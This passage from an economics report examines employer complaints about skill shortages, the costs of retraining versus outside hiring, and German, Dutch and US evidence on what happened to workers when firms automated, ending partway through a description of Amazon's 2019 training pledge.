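To get past general complaints about skills, the economists Andrew Weaver and Paul Osterman surveyed a nationally representative sample of American manufacturing plants in 2012 and 2013. They asked what reading, mathematics, computer and other skills the plants' core production workers needed, and about jobs that had stayed open for three months or more. These long vacancies are better evidence of hiring difficulty than vacancies in general, since any growing firm has some openings.

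The Economic Policy Institute's *Employee vacancies among U.S. manufacturing firms* shows that 76.3% of plants had no long-term vacancies. Long-term vacancies exceeded a tenth of employment at 10.6% of plants, so a minority had serious difficulty filling jobs. According to an institute report on the survey, the wages of production workers, particularly the best trained, had not risen as a shortage would imply. American labour unions help to fund the institute, so Cappelli's point about interested parties applies to it as well as to employers, although the vacancy figures come from the plants.

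Skill demands were generally modest. Long-term vacancies were more likely at plants that needed higher-level mathematics or reading, but not at plants that needed computer skills or at high-tech plants as a group. These findings fit poorly with the idea that new technology had outrun workers' skills, since a shortage of computer skills would be the most obvious sign of that.

Weaver and Osterman also asked plants with long-term vacancies why the jobs stayed open. The most common answer, from 41%, was that candidates lacked industry-specific skills, and 11% said the wages they offered were too low. People mostly learn industry-specific skills at work, so a plant can either hire from a competitor or train someone. If neither the plant nor its competitors train anyone, the pool of skilled workers shrinks every year as people retire.

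A plant may also have no vacancies because its manager has stopped bidding for contracts that need skills no local worker has. The survey would record no hiring problem there, so the figure of about one plant in four could understate the effect of missing skills by an unknown amount.

### The case for real shortages

Cappelli found employers' complaints most credible for the skilled trades. Small manufacturers had relied on high school vocational courses for recruits with basic workshop skills, and those courses shrank. The average number of credits that students earned in industrial arts, which include the trades, halved between 2000 and 2005. But machinists' pay had fallen by 20% in real terms over two decades, and the number of machinists' jobs had also fallen by 20%, so teenagers may have avoided the trade because its prospects were poor.

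Tests of adults give more support to the idea of a general gap. In the OECD's survey of adult skills, Americans ranked 17th in literacy and 22nd in numeracy out of 24 countries. American employers also paid a larger premium for these skills than employers elsewhere, as would happen in a shortage. In most countries younger workers scored better than older ones, but in the United States they did not. American schoolchildren had scored about average in international comparisons for decades, so Cappelli suspected that the difference arose after people left school, perhaps because workers elsewhere learned more on the job. If so, employers caused part of the gap they complained of by cutting training, although immigration may also account for some of it.

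The economists David Deming and Kadeem Noray offered a reason why employers might be short of technical skills even when universities produce plenty of graduates. New technology keeps adding skills to computing and engineering jobs and making old ones obsolete. Graduates in these subjects start with a large pay advantage over other graduates, but the advantage shrinks with experience, and many of them move into other kinds of work. The newest skills are always scarce because they did not exist when most engineers were trained.

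On this account, an employer can get up-to-date skills cheaply by hiring each year's graduates, much as German firms did with CNC in 1991, and has little reason to retrain an experienced engineer in a technique that will soon be out of date. But the firms in Cappelli's surveys hired few people straight from college, which weakens the account. They may have been getting new skills by hiring people a few years into their careers, but another employer had paid for those people to learn them.

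Germany provides a clearer case of scarcity, because the cost of hiring rose there. In a survey for 2022 and 2023 by Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training, BIBB (2025), 70% of firms called the market for skilled workers bad or very bad. Their complaints are supported by the cost of filling a skilled job, which had risen by 65% since earlier surveys, to about €13,700. The net cost of training an apprentice had risen by only 28%, so firms had a growing reason to train.

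### Higher requirements after the 2008 recession

In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn used online job advertisements to compare American cities that the 2008 recession hit hard with cities it hit less hard. They found that employers in the harder-hit cities raised the skill requirements in their advertisements by more, and that the difference was still there at the end of 2015.

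Such an increase may reflect a surplus of applicants, since an employer can ask for a degree to reduce the number of applications without changing the job. Cappelli cites research showing that employers raise requirements when good applicants are plentiful and lower them when labour is scarce. Alternatively, the jobs may have changed because firms had used the recession to bring in new technology.

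Hershbein and Kahn favour the view that employers raised their hiring requirements because technology was changing the work, rather than because high unemployment let them be choosier. The higher requirements outlasted the worst of the unemployment, and they accompanied greater investment in capital, such as computers, in the same cities and at the same firms. They also rose most in routine clerical and administrative occupations, where wages rose relative to other work. Employers who were merely being choosy would have had no reason to pay more.

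This is persuasive about the direction of change, though five or six years may not be long enough to rule out employer choosiness, since the American labour market took most of that time to recover. Job advertisements also show the workers employers want, who may not be the ones they hire. The 2016 version of Hershbein and Kahn's paper partly answers that objection, because it found the same shift among people actually employed. It also found that the change came partly from firms raising their own requirements and partly from newer firms taking the place of older ones. New firms have no existing workers to retrain, so some of the shift towards skilled workers involved no choice between retraining and replacement.

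A recession makes replacement cheaper for the firms that do face the choice. In the invented example, R was $35,000, including $10,000 for severance and $10,000 in extra pay for a newcomer with a scarce skill. Suppose sales collapse and the firm has to cut ten of its 50 jobs. It must pay severance to ten people anyway, so severance no longer adds to the cost of replacing workers whose skills are out of date. The firm can dismiss ten of those workers and hire ten people with the new skill when sales recover. By then many skilled people are out of work and will accept the ordinary wage, so the firm doesn't need to offer extra pay. R falls to $15,000, so the $21,000 retraining course isn't worth buying even if it is certain to succeed.

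Training costs less in a slump for a firm that intends to keep its workers, because workers with little to do lose less output by sitting in a classroom. Germany's short-time work scheme, under which firms cut hours and the state makes up part of the lost pay, gave employers a reason to keep workers. Muehlemann and Pfeifer (2013), in *The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany*, estimated that the scheme's use during the financial crisis saved firms around €2 billion in later hiring costs. American firms had little comparable help.

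The timing is also hard on workers. The Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?* quotes Hershbein and Kahn's warning that changes concentrated in recessions leave many people with outdated skills at once. A city's local college can probably cope if 100 clerks need new skills every year, but if 800 need them in one year, when nobody is hiring, some will wait a long time for a course and longer for a job.

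### What it costs to buy skills

Muehlemann and Pfeifer used a 2008 survey to measure hiring costs at 1,001 German firms with at least five employees. Filling a skilled job cost an average of €4,700, or a little over eight weeks' wages. About a third of this went on advertising, interviews and agencies, and the rest came from training and the new worker's lower productivity at first. German firms spent about 200% of a month's pay, compared with 244% for Swiss firms and between 34% and 156% for Californian firms. The studies used different methods, but if the ranking is right, replacing a worker costs American employers less, so fewer of them should find retraining worthwhile.

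The later figure of €13,700 reflects a 65% rise, which implies an earlier cost of about €8,300, not €4,700, so the surveys must have differed in what they counted or whom they asked. Muehlemann and Pfeifer also found, like the Swiss studies, that the cost per hire rises with the number of hires. A firm that hires 10% more people spends about 13% more in total. At that rate, doubling the number of hires multiplies the total cost by about two and a half and raises the cost per hire by about a quarter.

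These surveys cover only the period until a newcomer is up to speed. Bidwell (2011), in *Paying More to Get Less*, followed people for longer. He used personnel records from 2003 to 2009 for 5,260 workers in the investment banking arm of an unnamed American financial company. He compared people promoted into a job with people hired from outside into a similar one, allowing for rank, type of work, department and city.

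The outside hires earned around 18% more at the start than the promoted workers. They had more education and experience, but their managers rated their performance lower for the first two years, after which the two groups were level. The hires were 61% more likely to be dismissed at any given time and 21% more likely to resign. About one year of employment in ten at the bank ended in a dismissal, so if the annual rate for promoted workers was 10%, it would have been about 16% for outside hires. The hires who stayed got their next promotion sooner.

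The ratings came from managers, who may have rated people they knew more generously. Bidwell checked this by looking at traders and salespeople, whose results can be measured in dollars, and found a slightly wider gap among them. He found the same pattern of higher pay and lower ratings at another investment bank and at a publishing company.

With a premium of that size, the newcomer in the invented example would earn $9,000 more in the first year instead of $2,500. Bidwell's estimates suggest that the salary gap would take about seven years to close. If it shrank steadily, the extra pay over four years would total about $28,000, R would rise to $53,000, and retraining would break even at a success rate of about 40%. Few employers pay like an investment bank, so the premium in most offices is probably smaller.

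Bidwell's results on promotion somewhat overstate the advantages of retraining incumbents. A bank promotes people who have already shown that they can do most of the higher job, while a firm that retrains has to take the workers whose jobs are changing. Bidwell also left out the cost of preparing people for promotion. The workers in his study most like those retrained for a different job are the small group whom the bank promoted and moved to another part of the organisation at the same time, and they performed little better than outside hires. Workers who moved sideways at the same rank did perform better than hires, even though they had usually been doing badly in their previous job.

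Most of an existing worker's advantage seems to come from knowing the job and the people around it, and a change as big as Digital's moves of workers from the factory into sales probably eliminates that advantage.

### Why firms still buy

The most obvious reason to hire from outside is speed. A bank that needs 20 people for a new kind of trading in three months has no existing department from which to promote them. Bidwell suggests that firms hire from outside when demand for particular workers is growing very fast, or when there are too few juniors for each senior post. He found evidence against the idea that firms accept worse average performance in the hope of finding a few stars, as Croesus hired from outside less often for the positions in which individual performance varied most.

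Employers may also feel more certain about an outsider's skills. A candidate who has run the same system for three years has shown that they can use it, whereas the firm can only guess whether its own clerk will learn. But the firm knows far less about the candidate's attendance, temper and mistakes than about its clerk's, having met the candidate only for an afternoon. Outside hires at Croesus were no more likely than insiders to get the top rating and much more likely to get a poor one. Hires from agencies and headhunters did worse than those whom existing employees had recommended. Bidwell thought the bank might trust its headhunters too much.

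Accounting may also affect training budgets. Firms normally record training as an expense in the year they pay for it, even if the skill lasts ten years, but spread the cost of a machine over its working life. This makes courses easy to cut in a bad year. Turnover costs have no single line in the accounts. The agency's fee appears under recruitment, the newcomer's higher salary under payroll, and severance often in a one-off restructuring charge. The accounts do not record the newcomer's low initial productivity, which is the largest part of the cost in Germany.

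Training budgets also hide part of the cost of training, because some of it is recorded as payroll. A three-month course at an IBM plant cost roughly $21,000 in 1989, but only $9,000 of that came out of the training budget. A manager can still save the $9,000 by not approving the course, and nobody will ask that manager about the cost of replacing people two years later. This is a plausible explanation of how firms come to choose the more expensive option, but neither Bidwell nor Muehlemann and Pfeifer tested it.

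Employers tend to mention poaching, the old worry Becker had answered. Cappelli asks whether it is more than an excuse, since consulting and accounting firms routinely train liberal arts graduates on the job. Some employers did blame themselves. In a 2012 survey by an American association of corporate trainers, members most often said their organisations were short of skills because the strategy had changed and the workforce had not kept up. Cuts in training ranked third and the quality of applicants fourth.

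In the European survey, the main reason employers gave for not training was that they tried to hire people who already had the skills. That works only while someone else is training them. Cappelli suggests that small American manufacturers used to get their craftsmen by hiring apprentices away from larger firms, and had nobody to hire once those firms closed their apprenticeship programmes.

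## What became of workers whose firms automated, 1990 to 2020

Matched employer–employee data show whether a bookkeeper who left a firm after it changed its systems found similar work, took a worse job or retired early. Germany and the Netherlands keep records of who works for which employer and what the job pays, and economists have linked those records to surveys of how each employer changed. Training surveys count courses and workplace surveys count jobs, so neither tracks workers after they leave.

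### Routine workers at German firms that reorganised

Battisti, Dustmann and Schönberg (2023), in *Technological and Organizational Change and the Careers of Workers*, linked an annual survey of German firms that began in 1993 to social security records for everyone who had ever worked at those firms, so they could follow people who left. Their sample covers West German firms outside agriculture with at least ten employees, and the work histories run to 2010.

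Every three years from 1995, the survey asked whether in the previous three years the firm had:

- passed responsibilities and decisions down to subordinates
- introduced teamwork, or working groups with their own responsibilities
- set up profit centres, which are units that calculate their own costs and results
- merged or restructured departments

Battisti and colleagues scored each firm from zero to four for each period by counting its yes answers. On average, 44% of workers were at firms scoring zero, 43% at firms scoring one or two, and 12% at firms scoring three or four.

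None of the questions is about machines or software. Battisti and colleagues argue that reorganisation and new technology usually come together, as when a profit centre needs a new computer system. Firms that scored three or four invested more than twice as much in information technology per employee as firms that scored zero. But a firm that merged two departments only to save a manager's salary would also have scored a point.

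Between 1992 and 2010, the share of German workers in routine occupations fell from 41.6% to 32.4%. Changes in the mix of jobs inside continuing firms account for at least 80% of the fall, and firm closures and openings for less than a tenth. Most of the decline therefore took place at employers that had routine workers to retrain or let go.

The table shows what happened to people who held routine jobs at the start of a period. Each effect is the change that followed from one more yes answer, and "uncertain" marks estimates that could easily be zero.

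| Where 1,000 routine workers ended up | Usual number after 3 years | Effect of one more change | Usual number after 6 years | Effect of one more change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine job | 785 | −2.2 (uncertain) | 657 | −4.9 |
| Abstract job, same firm | 17 | +1.1 | 25 | +0.3 (uncertain) |
| Abstract job, another firm | 12 | +0.4 (uncertain) | 23 | +1.4 |
| Manual job | 22 | +0.4 (uncertain) | 33 | +1.6 |
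| No recorded job | 164 | +0.3 (uncertain) | 262 | +1.5 (uncertain) |

When a reorganisation moved routine workers out of routine work, most had moved up to abstract jobs three years later, usually at the same firm. A typical move was from warehouse worker to technician or data processing specialist. Reorganisation had no clear effect on routine workers' average earnings, even when those without a job were counted as earning nothing. Battisti and colleagues concluded that firms can get new skills by training their existing workers.

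But a firm that made all four changes would have moved only about six extra workers in every 1,000 into abstract jobs within three years. Most routine workers avoided harm because they stayed in routine jobs. The national share of routine work fell by only about half a percentage point a year, slowly enough for much of the decline to happen through retirements and resignations.

The six-year results are also less favourable to employers. By then, most of the extra moves into abstract jobs were to other firms, and about as many people had moved down into manual work. Some workers may have taken the skills they learned in training to other firms, or the early promotions may have gone to people who would have moved up a few years later anyway. The published figures do not show whether either explanation is correct.

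Firms that reorganised trained more of their workers. On average, 17.6% of workers took part in training, and each additional change raised the share by 1.3 percentage points. The increase was largest among workers with a university degree or a completed apprenticeship. Among those with neither, 7.5% usually took part, and each change added 0.8 points, compared with 3 points among graduates. The survey counted trainees at each firm without identifying them, so it is unclear whether the people who took the courses were the ones who moved up.

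To check whether reorganising firms had already been different, Battisti and colleagues compared 520 firms that made at least two changes, after a three-year period with none, with 2,626 firms that made none in either period. Routine workers moved into abstract jobs at similar rates in both groups before the reorganisations, but such moves became more common in the reorganising firms in the years when the changes took place. The reorganisations therefore probably caused the extra moves, unless something else, such as a new product, led firms to reorganise and promote people at the same time.

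### Why apprenticeships and unions made retraining likelier

Moves from routine to abstract jobs were concentrated at firms that already trained apprentices. Reorganising had no effect on these moves at the quarter of firms that had no apprentices. Each reorganisation moved about one extra routine worker in 1,000 into an abstract job at firms where apprentices made up about 3% of staff, and about five in 1,000 where they made up 11%.

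A German firm must employ qualified trainers before it can take apprentices. Those trainers can also teach adult clerks, so training costs the firm less and probably succeeds more often. If in-house trainers reduced the cost of the course in the invented example from $21,000 to $17,500, the chance of success needed to break even would drop from 0.6 to 0.5.

Union agreements made a similar difference. Battisti and colleagues treated membership of an employers' association as a sign that a firm recognised a union. By this measure, 52% of firms, employing 84.5% of workers, did so. At these firms, each change moved about 1.7 extra routine workers per 1,000 into abstract jobs, while at other firms it reduced the number by about two. German unions cannot veto layoffs, but they advise on training and run their own courses, which are often heavily subsidised. They also negotiate pay scales, which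 may compress wages and so give employers the reason to train that Acemoglu and Pischke described.

When Volkswagen switched its Zwickau plant from petrol to electric cars, which involved much more automation, it agreed with the union to retrain the workforce intensively.

Firms with many apprentices and firms with union agreements may also differ from other firms in ways the records do not capture. For example, managers who plan years ahead may both take on apprentices and retrain adults. Battisti and colleagues allowed for size, industry, region and how well a firm usually paid, which removes the most obvious differences but not differences in how far ahead managers plan.

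### Dutch firms that spent heavily on automation

In the Netherlands, by contrast, long-serving workers lost income when their firms automated. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (2020), Bessen, Goos and colleagues used a compulsory survey covering 35,567 firms between 2000 and 2016. The survey recorded what each firm paid outside specialists for automation, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems or automated customer service. This spending averaged 0.44% of total costs, and almost a third of the annual returns showed none.

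Firms' spending on automation came in bursts. Bessen and colleagues found that 29% of the firms they studied had at least one year in which automation costs were at least three times their usual level. A burst is a reasonable sign that a firm installed something substantial, although the survey does not record what.

Employment at firms that had a burst of automation grew about two percentage points a year faster than at other firms, so workers at firms without one would be a poor comparison. Bessen and colleagues instead compared workers at firms that automated at different times. For example, they compared workers at a firm whose burst came in 2005 with similar workers at firms whose burst came in 2010 or later. They counted only people with at least three years at the firm as incumbents, and matched them with others in the same sector who had similar earnings.

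| Outcome for incumbents, from the year of automation to four years later | Effect |
|---|---|
| Income from work | 1% lower in the first year, 3% lower in the fifth, about 10% of a year's pay in total |
| Chance of leaving the firm in the fifth year | 12.5%, compared with 8.8% |
| Days without work | 13 more, on top of about 82 |
| Daily wage while employed | no clear change |
| Unemployment and other benefits | about €600 more in total |
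| In early retirement in the fifth year | 2.0%, compared with 1.7% |
| Self-employed in the fifth year | 5.5%, compared with 5.2% |

The average incumbent worker lost about €4,000, and benefits replaced only 15% of that loss. The published version, *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (2025), puts the total loss at 9% of a year's pay, compared with 10% in the earlier version.

Most incumbents stayed at the firm, and their losses were probably small. The average loss across all incumbents may therefore understate how much those who left lost. If 10% of incumbents bore the total loss, each lost about a year's pay. The Dutch losses came from time out of work, whereas the German machinists who had trained before the CNC reform mostly kept working but at lower wages.

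Workers left gradually. Bessen and colleagues point out that workers with three years' service usually had permanent contracts, which made them expensive to dismiss, and that a new system can take years to work fully. Their figures combine resignations and dismissals, but the rise in unemployment benefits suggests that many workers did not choose to leave.

Workers hired less than three years before the automation lost nothing on average. They may have adapted more easily because they had less firm-specific skill to lose. Alternatively, firms may have hired them with the new system in mind, in which case some firms were gradually replacing workers, hiring for the new work before parting with the people who did the old work.

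Some of the workers who left were probably never replaced. *Firm-Level Automation*, a companion article by Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020), found that automating firms grew faster than others over the whole period, but that their employment growth slowed markedly around the time they automated. When a worker's job disappeared, the firm decided whether to keep that worker in other work, if it had any.

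The Dutch records do not list occupations and include schooling for only some workers, so they cannot show whether the workers who left were the ones whose tasks the new system took over. The published version reports larger losses among older workers, middle-educated workers and workers at smaller firms. *Automation Firm Size and Skill Groups* notes that Acemoglu and colleagues instead found losses among low-educated Dutch workers.

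Bessen and colleagues applied the same method to spending on computers. In a year of heavy computer purchases, firms spent about €2,500 per worker, compared with about €400 in other years. Workers already at these firms lost no income, left no more often and were out of work no longer. Computers may have mostly changed how people did their jobs, while the systems installed by the outside specialists were meant to do the work instead of people.

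### Industrial robots in Germany

The spread of robots is a more direct test of whether German employers kept their workers when machines took over tasks. Industrial robots weld, paint, assemble and pack without an operator, and employers can reprogram them for different tasks. By 2014 Germany had far more of them per worker than the United States.

In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues estimated each German county's exposure to robots from the industries it contained in 1994, because they had robot counts by industry but not by plant. A county with many car workers counted as highly exposed because car makers had installed more than 100 extra robots per 1,000 workers by 2014. Robot purchases could also reflect good or bad times in a particular German industry, so Dauth and colleagues based their estimates on how many robots the same industry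 had installed in other rich countries.

Manufacturing employment grew more slowly, or fell further, in exposed counties. Services to local businesses added enough jobs to make up the difference. The table shows how the loss in manufacturing jobs divides among groups of people, for each additional robot per 1,000 workers.

| Who held manufacturing jobs in 2014 | Effect per 10,000 manufacturing jobs in 1994 |
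|---|---|
| People still at the plant where they worked in 1994 | +17 |
| People who had moved to another manufacturing plant | −25 |
| People who entered the labour market after 1994 | −25 |
| People from other sectors, other regions or out of work | −14 |
| Total | −47 |

Robots made manufacturing workers more likely to stay at their original plant. The two groups of incumbents account for only eight of the 47 lost jobs, and newcomers account for the rest. These were mostly young people who started their careers in services because factories had fewer openings. AT&T's dial exchanges had a similar effect on young women in the 1920s and 1930s. They found other work, but many existing operators did not.

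Most of the workers whom plants retained because of robots moved to new occupations, which on average paid more, involved more abstract tasks and employed more graduates. These workers earned more than they otherwise would have, but those who had to leave their plant lost substantial earnings, so the average effect was close to zero. As in the Dutch study, the outcome depended heavily on whether a worker stayed with the firm.

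Dauth and colleagues asked whether employers kept workers because they valued their knowledge of the plant or because dismissing them was expensive. They compared German regions with high and low union membership. Exposure to robots raised workers' chance of staying at the same plant twice as much in the high-membership regions, which suggests that the cost of dismissal explains at least part of the retention.

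The regional comparison gives no evidence that protecting existing workers leaves fewer openings for young people. For each additional robot, strongly unionised regions lost 13 jobs for young entrants per 10,000, while weakly unionised regions lost 42. Both figures are imprecise, however, and regions with strong unions may differ in other ways.

The estimate of overall manufacturing job losses is also imprecise. Dauth and colleagues calculated the margin of error in two ways. Under the more cautious one, the estimated loss of 47 jobs is not statistically different from zero, but the increase in workers staying at their original plant still is. The evidence that incumbents stayed is therefore stronger than the evidence on how many jobs robots removed.

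In counties exposed to automation, more young people went to university and fewer took apprenticeships, and their jobs involved more abstract work. It is unclear whether they ended up worse off than they would have been in a factory.

### Firms that ran short of trainees

If firms can retrain their existing workers for a new technology, a shortage of young recruits should not delay its adoption for long. *No Kids, No Tech* (Lipowski, 2024) tests this using a school reform in two East German states. Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania and Saxony-Anhalt lengthened the school course that leads to university from 12 years to 13. The last pupils on the old course left in 2000 and the first on the new one in 2002, so almost nobody graduated in 2001. In Saxony-Anhalt the number of graduates fell from 9,400 to 400.

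About a third of such graduates normally started vocational training, often in media, shops or financial services. New training contracts with them fell by about 60% in both 2001 and 2002. Lipowski compared firms that had relied on these trainees with similar firms in the four East German states that did not change their schools.

The firms short of trainees temporarily cut investment per worker by about 20%, although the missing trainees normally made up only 3% of their workforce. Firms in the same states that did not train apprentices made no such cut. The training firms' machinery became more out of date, they bought less information technology, and they reorganised less. They did not raise trainees' pay, hire more trainees with less schooling, recruit more qualified workers, or expand training for existing staff.

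Lipowski's explanation is that someone has to learn a new technology, and young trainees are the cheapest people to teach. A firm that takes an experienced worker off the job for a month of training loses a month of full output. If it instead trains a newcomer who is 30% as productive, it loses less than a third as much.

Besides retraining or replacing workers, an employer can choose not to buy the machine. Its current workers then keep their jobs, at least for a time, but at a firm that is falling behind its competitors.

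These results seem to conflict with the finding that firms with more apprentices retrained more of their routine workers. Both could be true if existing workers learn new methods partly from trainees or alongside them, or if the same instructors teach both groups. The shortage was also temporary, and the states had decided on the longer course several years in advance. A firm that expects a normal supply of trainees in two years has good reason to postpone a purchase rather than pay to retrain its staff. Firms facing a permanent shortage might choose differently.

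German trainees also arrive with up-to-date skills. Lipowski cites earlier work with colleagues which found that technological change leads to revisions of the national training curricula. Each revision gives newcomers an advantage over people who qualified under the old curriculum, as happened when CNC graduates arrived in 1991.

### Age and new technology

In the German study of reorganisation, age mattered much more than type of job. The table shows the effect of one additional organisational change on routine workers of different ages.

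| Age at the start | Number per 1,000 usually working three years later | Effect on number working | Effect on number in abstract jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 862 | +0.9 (uncertain) | +1.5 |
| 30 to 49 | 917 | +1.0 (uncertain) | +1.6 |
| 50 to 54 | 740 | −2.1 (uncertain) | +1.4 |
| 55 to 59 | 416 | −13.3 | +0.2 (uncertain) |
| 60 to 62 | 200 | −5.3 | +0.2 (uncertain) |

Workers aged 50 to 54 moved up almost as often as far younger workers. Hardly any workers aged 55 or older did, and many stopped working instead, most of them permanently. A firm that made all four changes would have pushed about 53 in every 1,000 routine workers aged 55 to 59 out of work.

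Each technological change reduced the share of workers aged 55 and over who were still working by about 1.25 percentage points. The reduction was similar for routine and abstract jobs, and for workers with and without a university education. The loss of routine tasks cannot explain why managers and engineers stopped working at the same rate as clerks.

Battisti and colleagues suggest that the cause could be the short payback period that Becker described, or that older people may find the new skills harder to learn. The sudden change at 55 fits the first explanation better, since the ability to learn does not drop suddenly at that age. Even at firms that changed nothing, fewer than half of routine workers aged 55 to 59 would normally still have been working three years later. An employer who spent $21,000 on a course for one of them had at best an even chance of getting three years' use from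 it.

Early retirement probably also made it easier for both sides to end the job, because the employer avoided a contested dismissal and the worker had an income. This would make R lower for a worker of 57 than for one of 45, although seniority usually raises the cost of dismissal.

Earlier research had also found that technological change hurts older workers. Battisti and colleagues cite several studies, including Ann Bartel and Nachum Sicherman's from 1993 and Patrick Aubert, Eve Caroli and Muriel Roger's from 2006, as evidence that new technology and reorganisation lead workers to retire earlier. In the Dutch data, early retirement also rose by almost a fifth among incumbent workers at automating firms, so the pattern appears in several countries.

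Technology can also hurt experienced workers without reducing the number of jobs. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) linked American patents to the earnings of individual workers. It found that when technology made an occupation more productive, people entering it earned more but people already in it earned less. The losses fell mainly on older, white-collar and higher-paid workers, who had the most to lose when their skills went out of date.

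That is nearly the opposite of what happened with German robots, where existing workers kept their jobs and young people missed out. The type of technology may explain the difference. A robot reduces the number of workers a plant needs, and a plant that cannot easily dismiss people hires fewer instead. A new tool that changes the skills a job requires doesn't change the number of openings, but it favors people who learned it at school, which puts older workers at a disadvantage. If so, both young and older workers can lose when a firm cuts jobs and changes the skills it requires at the same time.

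### Why the Dutch and German results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies measured change. More than half of German workers were at a firm that had made at least one of the four changes in the previous three years, so those changes must include minor ones. By contrast, only 29% of Dutch firms had a burst of automation spending in 17 years.

The Dutch study also left recent hires, who made up about a third of the workforce and lost nothing, out of its main estimate. Including them would reduce the average loss one to two years after automation from 1.5–2% of annual pay to about 1%. The German estimates are precise enough to rule out a loss of that size for routine workers at firms that made one or two changes, but not at firms that made all four. The most disruptive German reorganisations may have cost workers nearly as much as Dutch automation did.

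The effect on workers also depended on what the firms bought. The Dutch study found no harm from computers when it applied the same method to the same country and years as for automation. In Germany, reorganisation went together with spending on information technology, so the German result may be closer to the Dutch result for computers than to the one for automation.

But this does not explain why robots made incumbent German factory workers more likely to stay, even though they took over those workers' jobs as directly as any Dutch warehouse system did. German institutions probably account for part of the effect, given the evidence on unions and apprenticeships. Dismissal costs alone cannot explain it, because Dutch workers with permanent contracts were also expensive to dismiss.

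The studies also used different comparison groups. Bessen and colleagues compared firms that automated early with firms that automated later, because automating firms were growing faster than others. Battisti and colleagues compared firms that reorganised with firms that did not. If the reorganising firms were also growing faster, their workers may have done as well as others only because that growth offset the harm. Battisti and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing each firm's periods of reorganisation with its other periods, and they still found no clear loss for routine workers.

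Dauth and colleagues compared regions, so their incumbents include workers at plants that bought no robots. A plant that automates can take business from a rival that does not, and keep its own staff while the rival's workers lose their jobs. Their German figures count both groups, while the Dutch figures cover only workers at firms that automated. This difference should make the German results look worse, which strengthens the case that German plants kept more of their workers.

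## Company retraining programmes and their measured results, 2013 to 2026

The German and Dutch records show what happened to workers after their firms automated, but not what the firms had taught them. Some large American employers have published figures on their own retraining. AT&T and Amazon ran two of the biggest programmes, and each later either employed fewer people in the kinds of jobs it had been training people for or cut thousands of office jobs.

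### AT&T's plan to retrain 100,000 people

In 2013 AT&T found that 100,000 of its 240,000 employees held jobs it would probably not need in ten years. Many of those 100,000 looked after landlines and the switches behind them, as Pressman (2017) reported in *Can AT&T Retrain 100,000 People?* Customers were giving up landlines, and mobile traffic was growing so fast that the company planned to replace 75% of its network hardware with software by 2020. Only about half of the roughly 135,000 people in its technology unit had training in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and AT&T expected that 95% of the unit would need it.

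Hiring on that scale looked impossible. PMI's *Inner Strength* quotes Bill Blase, the head of human resources, as saying the company would "probably pay through the nose" for software staff and still not find enough. R in the break-even condition was very high.

AT&T began the programme, known as Workforce 2020 or Future Ready, by simplifying its 2,000 job titles. Seventeen programming jobs, for example, became "software engineer". The company listed the skills each new job required and put the list online, along with the pay range, the number of openings and whether that kind of work was growing. The system compared each employee's skills with the list and assigned them a future job they could reach in a few years, though they could choose another. Employees then picked courses. Most were online lessons of a few hours or less, and employees who completed a set of them earned a "badge" on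 their profile. Some people took a "nanodegree", a technical course of six to 12 months, or an online master's degree in computer science from Georgia Tech. Staff with new skills could also try out a job for a limited period.

AT&T paid for the courses, but employees did much of the studying in their own time. Randall Stephenson, the chief executive, said that people who did not spend five to ten hours a week learning online would make themselves obsolete, according to Business Insider's *People who don't spend 5 hours a week online learning*. Five hours a week for 48 weeks is 240 hours, or six working weeks. At a salary of $50,000 a year, that time is worth about $5,800, which AT&T did not have to pay. At IBM in the 1980s, by contrast, wages made up more than half the cost of a course at the employee's own plant.

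Katherine Newman, a sociologist who studies retraining, told Pressman the programme was "impressive in a not altogether happy way", because people with no time to study at home might lose their jobs. In *John Palmer, AT&T's Chief Learning Officer, describes the challenges and rewards*, Palmer recalled other employees who chose not to take part. They expected to leave within three years and asked to stay on the old products until those disappeared, which Palmer said was fine. They reasoned, as Becker did, that they had too little time left to benefit from a long course.

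### How many people changed jobs

AT&T reported that by early 2017 its staff had completed more than 2.5 million short courses and 140,000 people were doing some kind of training for a future job. But according to Palmer's figures, the 165,000 badges awarded by then had gone to about 57,000 employees, roughly one in five.

AT&T filled more than 40% of its 40,000 vacancies in 2016, or at least 16,000, with internal candidates. It did not say how many it had filled that way before the programme, or how many of the moves were ordinary promotions. Palmer also said that trained internal applicants for technology management jobs were twice as likely to be hired as untrained ones. Some of that difference must come from differences between the people who chose to train and those who did not. Nathaniel Meyer, a technician who monitored telephone switches in Charlotte, took the Georgia Tech degree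 on nights and weekends and became a data scientist at the company in Texas. Before the programme existed, he had considered leaving work to study full time. He might have made a similar move without it, though probably with a student loan and perhaps at another company.

None of these figures show what happened to the 100,000 people whose jobs AT&T expected to disappear. The company still publishes its headcount and spending, which provide a partial check.

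| | About 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | about 270,000 | 133,033 |
| Spending on training | $250 million | $89 million |
| Training spending per employee | about $930 | about $670 |
| Hours of training per employee | about 74 | about 44 |
| Tuition aid | $34 million | $9.9 million |

The earlier figures come from Palmer's interview in WorkingNation's *AT&T employee initiatives help instill culture of lifelong learning*, and the later ones from AT&T's *Human Capital Management*. AT&T may not have counted training the same way in both years. Prices also rose in between, so spending fell by more in real terms.

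Part of the fall in headcount had nothing to do with skills, since AT&T parted with its satellite television business in 2021 and its media business in 2022. But the number of employees fell by another 17% between 2022 and 2025. In 2025 alone it fell by about 8,000 while AT&T hired more than 15,700 people from outside, so at least 23,000 people must have left. Many of them probably worked in shops and call centres, where turnover is usually high. Nearly 30% of the company's training hours that year went to new hires. Thousands of people in the old network jobs may have retrained successfully, and thousands more may have retired or been laid off, but only AT&T could work out the proportions.

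### Amazon's pledge and its layoffs

In July 2019 Amazon (2019) promised to spend more than $700 million on training 100,000 of its US employees, about one in three, by 2025. That was $7,000 each. The money went to several programmes:

- Amazon Technical Academy prepared employees from non-technical jobs to become software engineers.
- Associate2Tech gave warehouse workers 90 days of paid training for jobs as IT support technicians, with study time during the working week.
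- Machine Learning University taught employees who already had a technical background, in six-week modules that took up to a day a week.
- Career Choice paid up to 95% of warehouse workers' tuition for qualifications in occupations such as nursing and aircraft maintenance.
- Amazon also expanded its apprenticeships and its free courses in cloud computing.

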